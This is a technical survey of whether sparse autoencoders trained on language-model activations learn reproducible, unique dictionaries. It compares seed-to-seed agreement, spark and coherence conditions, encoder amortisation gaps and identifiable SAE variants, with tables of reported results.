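Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 atoms on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, and changed only the random seed. They matched the atoms of two runs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine. They counted an atom as shared if it had the same partner whether matched by encoder or decoder weights, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both cases. Only 42% of atoms were shared. With nine runs, about 35% of the atoms in a run appeared in none of the other eight. Two runs of SAEs with 131,000 atoms on the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

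A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45°, so these are large differences. Both runs use the same k, so uniqueness fails at the larger of their two errors. The overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose added atoms or raised k, and it rose with longer training. Many unshared atoms still had convincing explanations, so an atom can be easy to interpret without being canonical. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

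Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 atoms on activations of GPT-2. For each atom in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, about 75% of the other runs did. They called an atom stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. With more training, the share of unstable atoms fell but levelled off at about 8%. The table compares some of the SAE types they tested. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reproduces.

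| SAE type | Active atoms | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with l1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 62% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 50% |
| JumpReLU (learned thresholds) | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60% |

Song and colleagues measure consistency by the average absolute cosine between paired atoms. Their TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M scored 0.80 across three runs, with training settings chosen to give the highest score. Two unrelated random dictionaries of this size would score about 0.14. The average cosine was 0.96 for the most frequently active atoms and 0.51 for the least frequently active.

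Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than SAEs with an l1 penalty, while the other two studies found the opposite. One likely reason is that many atoms in Song and colleagues' l1 SAEs were rarely active, which lowered the average consistency.

### What agreement can prove

If an atom reappears in all 95 other runs, we can be 95% confident that a further run has at least a 97% chance of finding it. This confidence applies only to the training procedure, and an equally good dictionary could exist that the procedure never finds.

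Runs that share an architecture, a loss function and a data order can also make the same mistakes. If "dog" never appears without "animal", merging their atoms can make the codes sparser, and every run may learn the merged atom. When Wang and colleagues trained ordinary TopK SAEs on synthetic data with 100 known atoms, the learned dictionaries had an average cosine of 0.57 with one another but only 0.48 with the true dictionary. This result is a counterexample to Song and colleagues' proposal that agreement between runs is in practice a lower bound on agreement with the true dictionary.

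SAEs can also match the true atoms closely and still differ between runs. When Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 atoms on data generated from 80, the average cosine similarity was 0.95 with the true atoms but 0.77 between runs. When an SAE has more atoms than the data requires, different runs can learn different good approximations.

If two runs learn different versions of the same true atom, at least one version is off by at least half the angle between them. For example, if the versions are 45° apart, at least one is 22.5° or more from the true atom.

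Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the share of stable atoms fell sharply, so training bias alone doesn't explain the agreement. Automatically generated explanations of the atoms could still score highly for this model, so testing reproducibility revealed a problem that the explanation scores did not.

Even if the atoms of two SAEs matched perfectly, their codes could still differ. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two atoms can have a cosine of 1 and never be active on the same input, even when both SAEs reconstruct every activation exactly. Conversely, two orthogonal atoms can be active on exactly the same inputs, with their activations in a fixed ratio. In practice, similar directions and similar activations often occur together, but comparing decoders tests only the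 directions.

### Unstable atoms and small circuits

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable atoms, which differ from run to run, still lie in much the same region of activation space. To see how this could arise, they built a synthetic dictionary of 100 atoms in 32 dimensions. Eighty atoms pointed in general directions and the other twenty lay in a single plane. They trained TopK SAEs with k = 8 on sums of eight atoms. The SAEs recovered the first eighty almost perfectly, but the twenty in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs.

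Any three atoms in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark of this dictionary is at most 3. This is far from satisfying spark(D) > 2k, yet training recovered most of the dictionary. A low spark can therefore be a local problem that mainly affects the atoms in small circuits. If so, it would be sensible to search for small dependent sets among the atoms on which runs disagree.

The evidence for such sets in real SAEs is less direct. About 1,600 atoms were unstable in each run, and their effective rank, which measures how many dimensions they substantially use, was around 450 to 500. With k = 64, uniqueness fails only if some set of at most 128 atoms is linearly dependent, and atoms that share several hundred dimensions need not contain such a set. Gerasimov and colleagues also say that their synthetic model may not account for every unstable atom.

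### Dictionaries of different sizes

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses "canonical" in a stronger sense than a uniqueness theorem does. A canonical set of features must be unique, complete and atomic (no feature can be broken down further).

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested completeness by moving atoms from larger SAEs into smaller ones, using eight GPT-2 SAEs with 768 to 98,304 atoms and two Gemma Scope SAEs. Some atoms from the larger SAE resembled atoms in the smaller one and could replace them. Others had no close counterpart, and adding them usually reduced the error, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete.

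The two Gemma Scope SAEs show how width affects uniqueness. The one with 16,384 atoms, the width of the running example, used an average of 43.4 atoms per activation and had a mean squared error of 1.72. The one with 32,768 atoms used an average of 41.5 and had an error of 1.59. The wider dictionary was sparser and more accurate on average, so the narrower one is not the best description of these activations if competing dictionaries may have more atoms.

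Leask and colleagues tested atomicity by training a second SAE on the 49,152 atoms of a GPT-2 SAE. The second SAE expressed each atom as a sum of about four out of 2,304 simpler directions. For example, an atom for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for science, famous people and Germany, among others. These sums explained 55% of the atoms' variance, so the decompositions are only approximate.

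Sparsity itself can favour composite atoms. Leask and colleagues give the example of three shapes in three colours. With six atoms, one for each colour and each shape, it takes two active atoms to describe any coloured shape. With nine atoms, one for each combination, it takes only one. A training objective that rewards sparsity therefore favours the nine, although the six are more basic.

If the composite atoms were exact sums of a colour and a shape, they would also contain small circuits. "Blue square" plus "red circle" would equal "blue circle" plus "red square", so these four atoms would be dependent and an activation containing two coloured shapes could have two 2-sparse codes. The nine atoms would correspond to the edges of a graph that joins each colour to each shape, and their circuits would correspond to its cycles. The spark would be 4, so 1-sparse codes would be unique but 2-sparse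 codes would not always be.

### Coherence and conditioning

There are few published coherence figures for language model SAEs. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) gives the cosine between each atom and its nearest neighbour for Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. These cosines are well above those of random atoms, but few are extremely high, though in some of the SAEs between 10 and 100 atoms have a cosine above 0.97.

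With one such pair, coherence certifies uniqueness only for k = 1, and δ₁₀₀ is at least 0.97, which is far too high to guarantee l1 recovery.

Some of these pairs may be harmless. In one SAE with 262,000 atoms, the nearest neighbours of the atoms in question were all dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of more than 250 million tokens. Deleting dead atoms would remove those pairs without changing any of the codes in that sample. Even so, coherence can't certify more than k = 26 for any dictionary the size of the running example.

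Other studies report typical cosines between atoms, which are smaller than the cosine of the worst pair. In *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), the inner products between atoms of standard SAEs for vision models cluster sharply around zero. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports cumulative coherence for SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits. TopK dictionaries were the least coherent and ReLU dictionaries the most. On toy data, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) finds that the average absolute cosine is lowest when k, the number of active atoms in the SAE, matches the number in the true codes. That could help in choosing k, but a low average doesn't rule out a few nearly parallel atoms.

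*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* measures a property closer to what uniqueness requires. For each activation, it takes the 2k atoms with the largest encoder outputs and computes the eigenvalues of their matrix of inner products. It reports the average squared distance of these eigenvalues from 1, which was 0.183 for TopK SAEs with 4,096 atoms and k = 40 on Pythia-160M. A random dictionary of the same dimensions would score about 0.10, so the trained atoms are further from orthogonal than random ones, but not drastically.

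This average can't rule out a dependence among the 80 atoms. If one of their 80 eigenvalues is zero, it adds only 1/80, or 0.0125, to the average, so atoms with any score above about 0.013 could still be exactly dependent. The smallest eigenvalue of each set would be more informative, and a laptop can compute it in milliseconds, but it would cover only the sets tested.

### The encoder's amortisation gap

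An SAE's code may be poor even when its dictionary is good, because the encoder tries to solve an NP-hard problem in one quick pass. Researchers call this amortised inference, because one learned function replaces a separate optimisation for each input. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's codes and the best ones for the same dictionary. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for every activation.

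*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that the usual encoder can't recover the sparse codes of all k-sparse signals when k is at least 2, even if the dictionary has the restricted isometry property. The reason is the same as for the failure of the round-trip property. So even if a dictionary passed every test for unique codes, its encoder could still fail to find them.

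O'Neill and colleagues compared the standard encoder with a deeper network and with methods that optimise each code separately, using synthetic data with 16 atoms in 8 dimensions. The more sophisticated methods inferred the true codes substantially better with little extra computation. On GPT-2 activations, more expressive encoders also produced more interpretable features.

A user can check whether the encoder misses better codes by keeping the trained dictionary and replacing the encoder with another method, such as matching pursuit. Matching pursuit builds a code by repeatedly choosing the atom with the largest inner product with the remaining error. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *DB-KSVD*, report that their implementation of it typically takes less than a millisecond per activation, even for large dictionaries. If matching pursuit finds a k-sparse code with a smaller error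 than the encoder's, the encoder's code was not the best. If it finds none, a better code may still exist, because matching pursuit is also a heuristic.

Valentin and colleagues also used matching pursuit to train whole dictionaries, alternating between improving the codes and improving the atoms. On Gemma 2 2B, the results were competitive with SAEs on six benchmark measures. They take this as evidence that SAEs find strong solutions. The similar performance of two different methods is reassuring, but both could fall short of the best dictionary, and similar scores don't mean that they found the same atoms.

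### SAEs designed to be identifiable

Wang and colleagues tried to make dictionaries more reproducible by giving the atoms an order. Their ordered SAE is trained to reconstruct each activation from only the first l atoms, for many values of l, which puts the most useful atoms first. The method extends Matryoshka SAEs, which do the same for a few group sizes but do not order the atoms within each group.

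On the synthetic data with 100 known atoms, the ordered SAE's average cosine similarity to the true dictionary was 0.81, compared with 0.48 for an ordinary TopK SAE and about 0.5 for Matryoshka SAEs. It also had the highest agreement between seeds. On Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 atoms, the order of its atoms was much more consistent between seeds than for Matryoshka SAEs. But the average agreement between the atoms themselves was lower than for Matryoshka SAEs, because only the early atoms were more stable.

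A shared starting point can make dictionaries agree. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues trained ordered SAEs for Pythia-70M on two text collections, starting from the same seed. The average cosine between the dictionaries was about 0.8, higher than with different seeds. They suspect that the later atoms had barely moved from their initial values. This matters for Gemma Scope because all of its SAEs started from the same seed, as its developers told Paulo and Belrose.

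*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* changes the TopK design in three steps. AbsTopK keeps the k outputs with the largest absolute values, so coefficients can be negative and the dictionary doesn't need separate atoms for opposite directions. The identifiable SAE (iSAE) adds a penalty on the eigenvalue measure described above. The last version, iSAE-ME, replaces the single-pass encoder with five steps of refinement.

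The accompanying theorem requires D to nearly preserve the lengths of codes on the union of any two sets of atoms that occur in the data. Like Garfinkle and Hillar's weaker premise, this doesn't require checking the huge number of sets that never occur. If the codes are also varied enough and the reconstruction error is small, two such SAEs must have nearly the same dictionaries and codes. The paper notes that the guarantee may not extend beyond the training distribution. A later attempt to formalise the proof in Lean showed that one of the original assumptions about how varied the codes are was too weak, and the revised paper replaces it.

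The TopK SAE has a mean squared error of 0.166 on Pythia-160M. Since the training inputs have length 1, this corresponds to an error vector of length about 0.41, or 41% of the input's length. Two codes that each reproduce an activation this closely could be 0.8 apart even if all the atoms involved were orthogonal.

The table shows results for 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions with k = 40. The synthetic signals come from random unit atoms. Dictionary agreement is the average absolute cosine between seeds. Code overlap is the number of atoms that two runs both use for an input, divided by the number that at least one of them uses. The last column shows results when orthogonal matching pursuit, a refinement of matching pursuit, replaces the encoder.

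| Data | SAE | Squared error | Dictionary agreement | Code overlap, encoder | Code overlap, pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.172 |
| Synthetic | AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.914 |
| Synthetic | iSAE | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.913 |
| Synthetic | iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
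| Pythia-160M | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 |

The AbsTopK results on synthetic data make the amortisation gap visible. The dictionaries agree closely, and pursuit recovers mostly the same codes from them, but the encoders overlap by less than half. The five-step encoder removes nearly all of this gap. (TopK does badly here partly because the true codes contain negative coefficients, which it can't represent.)

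On Pythia-160M, the five-step encoder again has the lowest error, but its dictionaries and codes are the least reproducible of the four. The eigenvalue penalty lowers the conditioning score from 0.183 to 0.114, close to that of a random dictionary, and makes the codes found by pursuit more reproducible. But plain AbsTopK is the most stable with the SAE's own encoder. The paper suggests that the remaining instability comes mainly from optimisation.

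Both designs were the most reproducible in their synthetic tests but fell behind simpler alternatives on real activations. The synthetic tests satisfy conditions that nobody has verified for a language model. The synthetic dictionaries are random, so they have full spark with probability 1, and the signals are exact sums of a known number of atoms. For real activations, the right k is unknown, the atoms may overlap heavily, and some features may always occur together.

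Good scores on synthetic data can also be misleading. In Song and colleagues' small experiment, the SAE with an l1 penalty scored 0.63, which is barely better than chance, because a random dictionary would score about 0.6 in only eight dimensions.
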